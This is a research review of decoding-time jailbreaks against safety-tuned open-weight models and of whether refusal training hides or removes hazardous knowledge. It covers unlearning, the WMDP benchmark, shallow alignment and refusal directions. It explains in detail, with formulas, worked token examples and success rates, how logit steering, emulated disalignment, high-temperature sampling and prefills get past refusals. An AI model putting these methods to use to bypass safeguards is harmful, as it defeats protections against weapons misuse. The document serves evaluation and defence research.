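# Suppression versus removal: what decoding-time jailbreaks reveal about hazardous knowledge in safety-tuned models

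## What is the difference between a model that withholds knowledge and one that lacks it?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The companies that build them train them to refuse dangerous requests, especially requests for hazardous knowledge. This is information that would help someone cause serious harm, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A decoding-time jailbreak does this by interfering with how the model chooses each word as it writes. When such an attack works, the natural inference is that the model had the knowledge all along and the refusal only hid it. That inference matters to anyone who tests AI systems for danger, and to researchers who try to delete hazardous knowledge instead of hiding it.

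### From tokens to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 7.4.

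Decoding is the step that picks a token from these probabilities. Decoding software may take the most probable token each time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again. This software sits outside the neural network, so whoever controls it can alter the logits before a token is picked, without changing the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Many decoding-time jailbreaks are based on this technique, called logit steering.

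### Where knowledge enters, and where refusal does

Nearly all of a model's training is pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. A model that reliably continues "The World Health Organization dates from" with "1948" must store the date in its weights. It learns information from virology papers and hacking tutorials in the same way.

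Post-training typically follows pretraining and a supplemental stage, as in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). It consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Refusal training is the part of post-training that uses examples and rewards to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, described it as developers' primary safeguard against malicious use. A model can meet the objective of refusal training by declining to answer, even if its weights still contain the hazardous knowledge.

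The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that post-training adds little knowledge. In a 2023 formulation quoted by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training". This is too strong as a claim about all post-training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that suitable post-training made models much better at taking in new knowledge and using it in multi-step questions. The hypothesis looks better supported for refusals. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that shallow changes to a base model were enough to reproduce safe behaviour, while a gap remained on mathematics problems and other knowledge-intensive tasks.

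### Knowledge, capability and propensity

Knowledge is information stored in the weights. Capability is the ability to use that information to complete a task, and propensity is the tendency to do so when asked. A model's weights can contain every fact in a chemistry textbook and the model can still fail to plan a synthesis, while a model that could plan one may refuse.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks and is monotonic, meaning that having more of it does not make success less likely. Propensities are not monotonic, since a model can refuse too little or too much. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound on the suitable strength of the tendency. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, many existing tests confuse propensity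 with capability or with a refusal mechanism.

Some developers report a model's willingness to help separately from its knowledge. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sorts risky behaviour into abuse potential (such as vulnerability to jailbreaks), concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives an "answer rate", the share of requests breaking the company's policy that the model assisted with, which was 7% for one version and 5% for the other. Those figures measure willingness, and would be the same whether the model had expert knowledge of weapons or none.

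A model's answers can fail to reflect its knowledge even when no one has trained it to refuse. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models (2023)* compares models' answers to prompts about language with the probabilities they assign to the sentences themselves. A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the probabilities lack the information.

### Suppression and removal

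*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a fact in a neural network can't be found and deleted like a row in a database, because training spreads information across weights that people cannot read directly. The paper separates two goals that are often both called "unlearning": targeted removal of the effect of training data from the model, and targeted suppression of content in its outputs. Weights are harder to inspect than outputs, so it takes a further test to tell which goal a method has reached.

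Suppression and removal can be distinguished by how much data and computing it takes to recover the knowledge. A model whose knowledge is suppressed stops expressing it but still holds it, so someone can recover it with a small fraction of what it would take to teach a model that never had it. If the knowledge has been removed, restoring it takes about as much data and computing as teaching it from scratch.

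The founding year of the World Health Organization makes a harmless example. Imagine three models that all fail to give it when asked:

- A refusing model declines every question about founding dates, but completes the answer with "1948" if someone writes its first few words.
- A scrambled model outputs nonsense whatever the opening. After some fine-tuning (a short stretch of further training) on the founding dates of other organisations, "1948" returns, although no training example contained it.
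- A filtered model comes from a body of text without the date, and practice on other organisations leaves it guessing.

The refusing model and the scrambled model both still hold the date, at different depths. Only the filtered model lacks it.

The definition is also harder to apply to a single fact, such as this date. Teaching one fact takes only a sentence or two, so restoring it and teaching it for the first time take similarly little training. Comparing the training each requires suits whole bodies of knowledge, such as a language or a branch of virology. For single facts, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) offers a stricter criterion, with the same organisation as its example. If unlearning has fully removed the year, 1948, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been had the true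 year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, *U*(θ), and the correct answer, *Y*, is zero: *I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0. The criterion covers only facts that no one could work out from other things the model has learned.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that models with nearly the same outputs can relearn a language at different speeds. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle. All three then behaved like models without Korean. When the researchers fine-tuned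 each on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the third model learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared when they used multiplication and division in place of Korean.

This result is evidence against any purely behavioural definition of forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense (2026)*, a survey, distinguishes three levels: behavioural suppression, a weakening of the internal representation, and "true forgetting", at which a model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. The formerly bilingual model met that last condition on the texts in the experiment but failed it as soon as training resumed. The condition is therefore adequate only if it also covers how the model behaves under further training.

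The ladder is right that there are degrees. Lee and colleagues also produced intermediate cases by mixing random noise into the weights of a suppressed model and then repairing the damage through copying; more noise bought more resistance to relearning, at a higher computing cost. Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a way to put such degrees into numbers. They define the complexity of a task, *C*(*T*), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The information that a model θ holds about the task is the saving it brings:

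*I*(*T*; θ) = *C*(*T*) − *C*(*T* | θ)

Here *C*(*T* | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when given access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a patch to the weights, and all of them count in bits, so very different interventions can be compared. Their tasks included mathematics and translation, and for some tasks 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt a model to perform strongly. Pretrained models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. They did not study refusals, but the same measure would count a jailbreak as a program. If a very short jailbreak restores the answers, the model already contained nearly everything needed to produce them.

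Measuring how much training it takes to recover knowledge still has two problems as a test. First, Deeb and Roger object that relearning time usually lacks a reliable baseline. If knowledge returns after 200 training steps, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need. Lee and colleagues trained such a model for comparison, which is affordable at 100 million parameters but rarely at the size of a leading commercial system. Second, some methods work by making fine-tuning itself slow or unstable, so recovery takes longer even though the information is still in the model.

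Removal is not a complete guarantee either, because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, a model retrained without certain documents may still produce what they contained by generalising from the rest. The remaining documents might be enough for a model to do this with chemistry.

### The WMDP benchmark

Most experiments on deleting hazardous knowledge from models test for that knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in three subjects, so blind guessing scores 25%. (An early summary by the Center for AI Safety, which co-led the project, gives 4,157, the count before revision.) Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, and left out the most sensitive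 items. The table gives the number of questions in each subject, with 2024 scores for Zephyr-7B, a small model with public weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Subject | Questions | Zephyr-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 63.7% | 82.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 44.0% | 55.3% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 45.8% | 64.7% |

These scores overstate how much a model knows, because it can guess some answers correctly. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that simple assumption, Zephyr's 44% in cybersecurity corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers.

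Some evidence suggests that the proxy works. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and tested two models on them before and after an unlearning procedure. Each time, accuracy on the unpublished questions was close to accuracy on the public ones.

A high score does not show that a model is dangerous. Picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it unprompted, and Li and colleagues note that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. In March 2024, TIME reported that GPT-4 scored 82% in biology, but also cited research suggesting that it gave would-be bioterrorists no more help than the internet did. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that inadequate benchmarks and too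 much faith in hands-on skill as a barrier can create a false sense of security.

The meaning of a low score is more contentious. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which co-led the project, told TIME that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied, in effect, that the test shows whether a model readily answers but may not show whether it still contains the information.

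Multiple-choice benchmarks are usually scored by checking which of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit. One letter scores highest even when the model would refuse to answer in conversation, so the benchmark can detect knowledge that a chat would not reveal. However, refusal training or unlearning may disturb those four logits while leaving the knowledge intact elsewhere in the model.

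### Access through an interface, and possession of the weights

How easily someone can recover suppressed knowledge depends on their access to the model. Customers who use a company's interface send text and receive tokens, sometimes with logits or a fine-tuning service as well. Apart from the model's own refusals, the company can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. In xAI's tests of Grok 4.1, an input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the requests included an attack on the filter.

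Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can bypass the filter, rewrite the decoding software, inspect the network's inner layers and fine-tune the weights, and no provider can cut off their access. Li and colleagues limited their claims for unlearning to models behind an interface, because an attacker with the weights could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. A refusal that holds up tolerably behind an interface can therefore offer almost no protection in a downloaded copy of the same model. Suppression and removal differ in what remains in the weights, so a test to distinguish them has to assume an attacker who has the weights.

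A successful attack sets an upper bound on the effort needed to recover knowledge from a model, provided that the answer is correct and the attack did not supply the knowledge itself, either in its training examples or through a second model used to steer the first. When an attack fails, the knowledge may be absent or the attacker may have tried the wrong method, so the failure does not establish a lower bound.

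## How does changing next-word probabilities get past a model's refusals?

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking is a decoding-time attack that uses two small models to change a large model's next-word probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in early 2024) tests it on open-weight chat models. The large target model and one of the small models have been through refusal training. The other small model is a copy of that small model, fine-tuned until it stopped refusing. Comparing the two small models' predictions shows which tokens become more likely once refusals are gone, and the attack applies that shift to the large model's predictions.

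### The formula, and one step of it

At each position in the answer, all three models read the same request and the same words so far. Write *L*(*y*) for the probability that the large model gives to token *y*, *U*(*y*) for the small unsafe model's probability and *S*(*y*) for the small safe model's. The attack replaces *L*(*y*) with

*P*(*y*) = *L*(*y*) × (*U*(*y*) / *S*(*y*))^*α* / *Z*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and at *α* = 0 the large model's probabilities don't change. *Z* is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

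Suppose that a large model declines all questions about founding dates, and someone asks it when the World Health Organization began. With *α* = 1, the first word of the answer might come out like this:

| Next word | Large model | Small unsafe model | Small safe model | Unsafe ÷ safe | Large × ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
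| "Sure" | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Any other | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The large model gave "Sorry" about 11 times the probability of "Sure". The small models' ratios multiply the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" by 153, which makes "Sure" about 14 times as likely as "Sorry". At *α* = 0.5, the two words would have similar probabilities, 0.51 for "Sure" and 0.46 for "Sorry".

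Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the attack takes the difference between the small models' logits, multiplies it by *α*, and adds the result to the large model's logits. Any constant left over cancels in the softmax. The attack is therefore a form of logit steering.

The small models may have little effect a few words later. Suppose the answer so far is "The World Health Organization dates from" and both small models give "1948" a probability of 0.40. The ratio for that token is then 1. If their probabilities for the other tokens also match, the large model's own probability for "1948", perhaps 0.95, doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues found that safe and unsafe models differ most over the first few tokens of an answer, so the small models alter the large model's probabilities less as the answer gets longer.

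The arithmetic also has ordinary uses. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) describes taking the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and those of its untuned version, and adding it to the logits of a large untuned model. The large model then behaves much as if it had been tuned, although its weights don't change.

### Results on the models of 2023

The hardest target was Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Without an attack, it answered 0.2% of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. When a pair of 7-billion-parameter models steered it, it answered 99.2%. On a second set of 100 harmful questions, the attack raised its answer rate from zero to 100%.

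In these figures, an answer counts as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, so an evasive or useless answer can also count. The 99.2% is therefore good evidence that the refusals disappeared, but weaker evidence about the content of the answers that replaced them.

Zhao and colleagues report attack success above 99% on five models from three organisations, but three of those models already answered most AdvBench instructions without any attack: Baichuan2-13B answered 67.7%, Vicuna-13B 85.0% and InternLM-20B 92.1%. Nearly all the evidence that steering defeats refusals therefore comes from the two Llama 2 chat models, which answered 0.2% and 1.3% before steering. When the researchers translated 200 questions into Chinese, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 78.5% of them without steering.

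The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of unsafe helper. With a helper of only 1.3 billion parameters, success against the 70-billion-parameter model fell to 74.0%. With an untuned base model as the helper, it was 35.7%, so the near-perfect rates depend on a helper fine-tuned for the purpose. A base model has had neither refusal training nor conversational training, and the ratio between its probabilities and those of a small chat model probably reflects both gaps.

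Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, later re-tested weak-to-strong steering on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, using GPT-4 to score how much harmful information each answer contained. The average score rose from 0.39 without the attack to 1.26 with it. Steering made almost no difference (0.42 against 0.41) on a version of the model hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to break off harmful output. The helper model had only one billion parameters, so the poor result may be due to both the helper and the target.

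### Running the safety training backwards

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack that requires no fine-tuning. The attack uses a base model and the safety-trained model made from it.

The reasoning starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning. Suppose training maximises a reward *r* while penalising the model for drifting away from its base version. The best possible outcome, for a whole answer *y*, is

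safe(*y*) = base(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

Anyone with both models can therefore work out the reward, up to a constant, as log(safe(*y*) / base(*y*)). If the training was for safety, this quantity is high for refusals and low for harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues checked this on a public dataset of safe and harmful replies and found the expected pattern. Emulated disalignment then reverses the sign of the reward and asks what a model trained on *that* would produce. The solution is proportional to

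base(*y*)^(1+*α*) / safe(*y*)^*α*

so the attack can sample from it without training anything. The formula is exact for complete answers. In practice the attack applies it one token at a time, which is an approximation.

The small models in the worked step can stand in for the base and safety-trained versions. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.85 and the safety-trained model gives it 0.05, then the combined probability at *α* = 1 exceeds 0.99. The base model would mostly have answered anyway, and the method makes an answer even more likely.

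Zhou and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on three sets of queries and averaged the share of harmful responses. Half of the queries were innocuous. When instructed to behave maliciously, the safety-trained model gave harmful responses 2.1% of the time and the base model 21.3%. Emulated disalignment raised the rate to 37.0%. They say the attack doubles the harmfulness of base models, which slightly overstates the result, since harmfulness rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across four model families.

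This attack is weaker evidence about what refusal training leaves in place than it first appears, because the harmful content can come from the base model, which was never trained to refuse. The attack uses the safety-trained model mainly as a guide to what to avoid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a way to make base models more harmful. This also explains why hardening appeared to make matters worse in the re-test by Wang and colleagues, where emulated disalignment scored 3.02 on the ordinary Llama 3 model and 3.36 on the hardened one. Hardening the safety-trained model doesn't change the base model, and may even sharpen the contrast between them.

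As *α* rises, the rate of harmful responses climbs and then falls. One possible reason is that the ratio also amplifies differences that have nothing to do with safety. If the base model gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.001 and the safety-trained model gives it 0.00001, the ratio multiplies that token's weight by 100. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a series of progressively safer models. Reversing safer models produced more harmful responses, until at the strongest setting the reversed models tended to give brief answers with little harm in them. On a small Qwen 2.5 model in the later re-test, emulated disalignment scored 0.60, well below the model's score of 2.14 with no attack.

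### Sampling settings

An attacker can also change the probabilities without a second model by raising the temperature, a number *T* that divides every logit before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities. In the worked step, the large model gave "Sorry", "Sure" and everything else probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If "everything else" is treated as a single token, *T* = 2 changes these to about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. "Sorry" is still the most likely token because temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking, but the chance that at least one of ten independent answers opens with "Sure" rises from 57% to 90%.

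Two further settings also limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-*k* restricts the draw to the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. In 2023 Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed that varying such settings could undo the refusals of open-weight models. Zhao and colleagues ran this attack to compare it with their own. Taking the best result over different temperatures, they got 94.0% success on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 80.3% on the 70-billion-parameter one. But GPT-4 rated the answers much less harmful than the steered ones, and these success rates come from the same lenient phrase-matching test as before.

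Adding a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, stopped Huang and colleagues' attack entirely. Weak-to-strong steering still succeeded on 96.5% to 100% of requests when the model had a system prompt.

Newer open-weight models resist high-temperature sampling better, though not completely. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models, including members of the Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 families. They first found the prompts each model refused when the software always took the most probable token. At *T* = 2, on average 91.9% of sampled responses to those prompts were still coherent refusals. Over ten samples per prompt, however, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

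Those percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones from 2023. A panel of three classifier models, rather than a list of phrases, judged the responses, and half of the test prompts were ones a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals were probably mistakes. Still, a model that refuses nine times in ten can look safe in a single trial but fail when someone asks repeatedly. Howard and colleagues propose that the decoding software first check whether the most probable answer begins as a refusal and, if it does, return that answer. This raised the average to 98.3%. It protects a service whose operator runs the software, but not a downloaded copy of the model.

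### Starting the answer for the model

A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continues. Normally the model chooses its first token given only the request *x*. With a prefill of *k* tokens, the first token it chooses is number *k* + 1, with probability

*P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ)

where the *ŷ* are the words supplied. The attacker leaves the model's calculation alone and changes what it reads. Given the opening "The World Health Organization dates from", even a refusing model is in the middle of a sentence that a year completes naturally and an apology does not.

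Prefills began as a convenience. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended them for skipping preambles or making a model write in a fixed data format. For example, an opening bracket is enough to start a list.

The largest test of prefill attacks on recent open-weight models is by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 general types of prefill on 50 models from six providers, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. Their main test set had 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because a model may eventually answer a repeated request even without a prefill, they also made 115 attempts at each request without one, matching the number of attempts with prefills.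 An updated DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests without any prefill.

When attackers could try every type of prefill, their success rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models. It was still 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent models. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

The scoring was stricter than a search for refusal phrases, because an answer counted only if two automated graders both judged it substantially helpful. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the answers were factually correct, but they expected most to be, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. Their requests also called for general information and little reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence about difficult technical problems.

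Prefills can fail, often because of their wording or position. Openings that merely agreed to help had an average success rate of 19.6% across six recent models, while openings that mentioned the subject of the request did better. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar result from 2023, when forcing Llama 2 to begin with "Sure" worked 33% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasons in a separate stage before it answers, and prefills placed in that stage succeeded on only 25% of requests, though other prefills got past the model.

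A prefill that bypasses reasoning can also make a model less capable. In one case, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. It also became worse at problems that required several steps. Such prefills probably impair recall of stored facts less than they impair calculation.

In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), refusal rates fell sharply as the harmful text prefilled into the model's answer grew from tens to thousands of tokens. The paper's proposed defence inserts certain tokens partway through the answer to prompt the model to reassess it, and this restored refusal rates to nearly 100% at every length tested. So a model that is well into a harmful answer can still detect that it is harmful, but an attacker who runs the decoding software can leave out the inserted tokens.

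### What access each method requires

| Method | What the attacker must control or see | Other models | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong steering | The target's logits at every step | A small safe model and a small unsafe one | Yes |
| Emulated disalignment | Full token probabilities at every step | The base version of the model | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Temperature or cut-offs, with repeated draws | None | No |
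| Prefill | The first words of the answer | None | No |

The two steering attacks combine probabilities token by token, so the models must divide text into the same tokens. If entry 500 is "Sure" in one vocabulary and "cat" in another, multiplying their probabilities produces nonsense. Models from one family usually share a vocabulary, and models from different families sometimes do. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) loosens this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions about single bytes, which all models have in common. It applied the same arithmetic across two families for a harmless purpose, using a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to give Llama 3.1 8B the benefits of instruction tuning.

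Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has everything in the second column. Customers of a closed model have much less, and providers have been withdrawing some of it. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists temperature, top-*p*, token probabilities and adjustments to individual logits as unsupported. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that describes token probabilities as unsupported on GPT-5 models. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models return an error if given a prefilled answer.

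### Why the attack is cheap

Weak-to-strong steering generates its answer in a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues estimate that attacks that search for a prompt by trial and error need about a thousand runs of the model, plus about a hundred rounds of the more computation-heavy calculation used in training. Trying different sampling settings takes about ten runs. Steering also adds little computation to its single run. Two 7-billion-parameter models together have a fifth as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter target, so they add about 20%, and a pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models adds 3.7%. Wang and colleagues timed the attack on Llama 3 8B at 1.39 seconds, compared with 937 seconds for a prompt search.

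These estimates leave out the hardware needed to run the large model, which is substantial for 70 billion parameters, and the work of making the unsafe helper by fine-tuning a small model on examples of harmful answers. Fine-tuning the small model takes far less compute than fine-tuning the large one, and the same helper can be used for every request and with any larger model that has the same vocabulary. But the examples may themselves contain hazardous knowledge, so the attack's low compute requirements don't by themselves show that the large model's knowledge is easy to recover.

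## What does refusal training change inside a model, and what does it leave in place?

Refusal training changes a model's next-word probabilities most at the start of an answer, so two small models can steer a much larger one by changing little more than its opening words. A small part of the network's computation seems to control whether the model refuses, while most of what the model learned in pretraining remains. Fewer experiments have tested whether that includes accurate hazardous knowledge.

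### The first few tokens

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two models that give token *y* the probabilities *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*), it is the sum over the vocabulary of

*P*(*y*) × log(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

The divergence between two models is zero when their probabilities match, as they do for the small safe and unsafe models at "1948". On the first word, where the safe model gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.90 and the unsafe one gave it 0.10, their divergence is about 1.8, using natural logarithms.

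Zhao and colleagues based their finding about the first few tokens on this measure, averaged over 500 samples. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. The two models also shared more than half of their ten most probable tokens, and the overlap increased with length. Because the unsafe model was made from the safe one, the comparison shows what changes when refusals are undone, and only indirectly what refusal training had changed.

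Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a more direct comparison, between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and their base models. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions, then measured the divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of those answers. The divergence was again far larger over the first few tokens than later.

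The chat models' refusals were also very uniform. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Starting a base model's answer this way is almost enough to make it safe. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned in pretraining that text beginning with such an apology rarely goes on to comply.

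The arithmetic of probabilities explains why training can stop there. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

*P*(answer | request) = *P*(first token | request) × *P*(rest | request, first token)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second factor is still 1. Ordinary training methods give little reason to change the second factor. People who write example answers don't include refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once those start with refusals, the model rarely produces harmful continuations that could be penalized.

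Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed the most. In a related experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate to 88.9%. Fine-tuning that strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens, and weakly penalised changes to later ones, kept the rate to 4.6%.

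Training can also affect later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues gave the same chat model extra training that included 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. Its divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, and the success rate of a 40-token prefill fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from a staged training method. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 for this method at positions 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for standard training. Shallow refusal is therefore a common result of ordinary methods rather than a fixed property of language models. Deeper refusal is still suppression, though, since fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break the retrained Llama model's refusals.

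### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers often look for a direction in these activations that represents a concept. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found one direction that largely controlled refusal. When they removed this direction, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

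Removing the direction barely affected the models' other abilities. Llama-3-70B scored 79.8% instead of 79.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 90.8% instead of 91.2% on school mathematics problems. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2.3 points for this model. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The stable scores show that refusal can be separated from general ability, but they don't show what a model knows about weapons, which these tests don't cover.

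A single direction doesn't explain every refusal. With its refusal direction removed, Llama-2-70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4% when it had its standard one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, although they shared a core. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work from 2025 by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

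Researchers at Apple have studied individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a model. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) distinguish refusal neurons, which control whether a model expresses harmful knowledge, from concept neurons, which they describe as encoding that knowledge. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Suppressing one refusal neuron was enough to bypass refusals on a wide range of harmful requests, and strengthening one concept neuron made models produce harmful content in response to innocent prompts.

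The two interventions act on different parts of the network. The evidence supports calling these neurons "concept neurons" more than it supports the claim that they hold knowledge, because a neuron may shift a text's topic to explosives without making the information about them correct.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in three models of seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token after it, just before the answer begins. To separate the two concepts, they used harmful requests that the models answered and harmless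 ones that they refused. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, but by whether the model was about to refuse just before the answer.

The researchers then extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions represented harm, both should have produced "Certainly". A weakness of the test is that "No" here answers a question rather than declining a request, and the refusal direction may partly represent negative replies in general.

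A second, simpler experiment also supports the separation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of those requests hardly changed.

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the direction for recognising harm and the direction for refusing across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. It was about −0.9 in early layers and approached the value for random pairs in deep layers.

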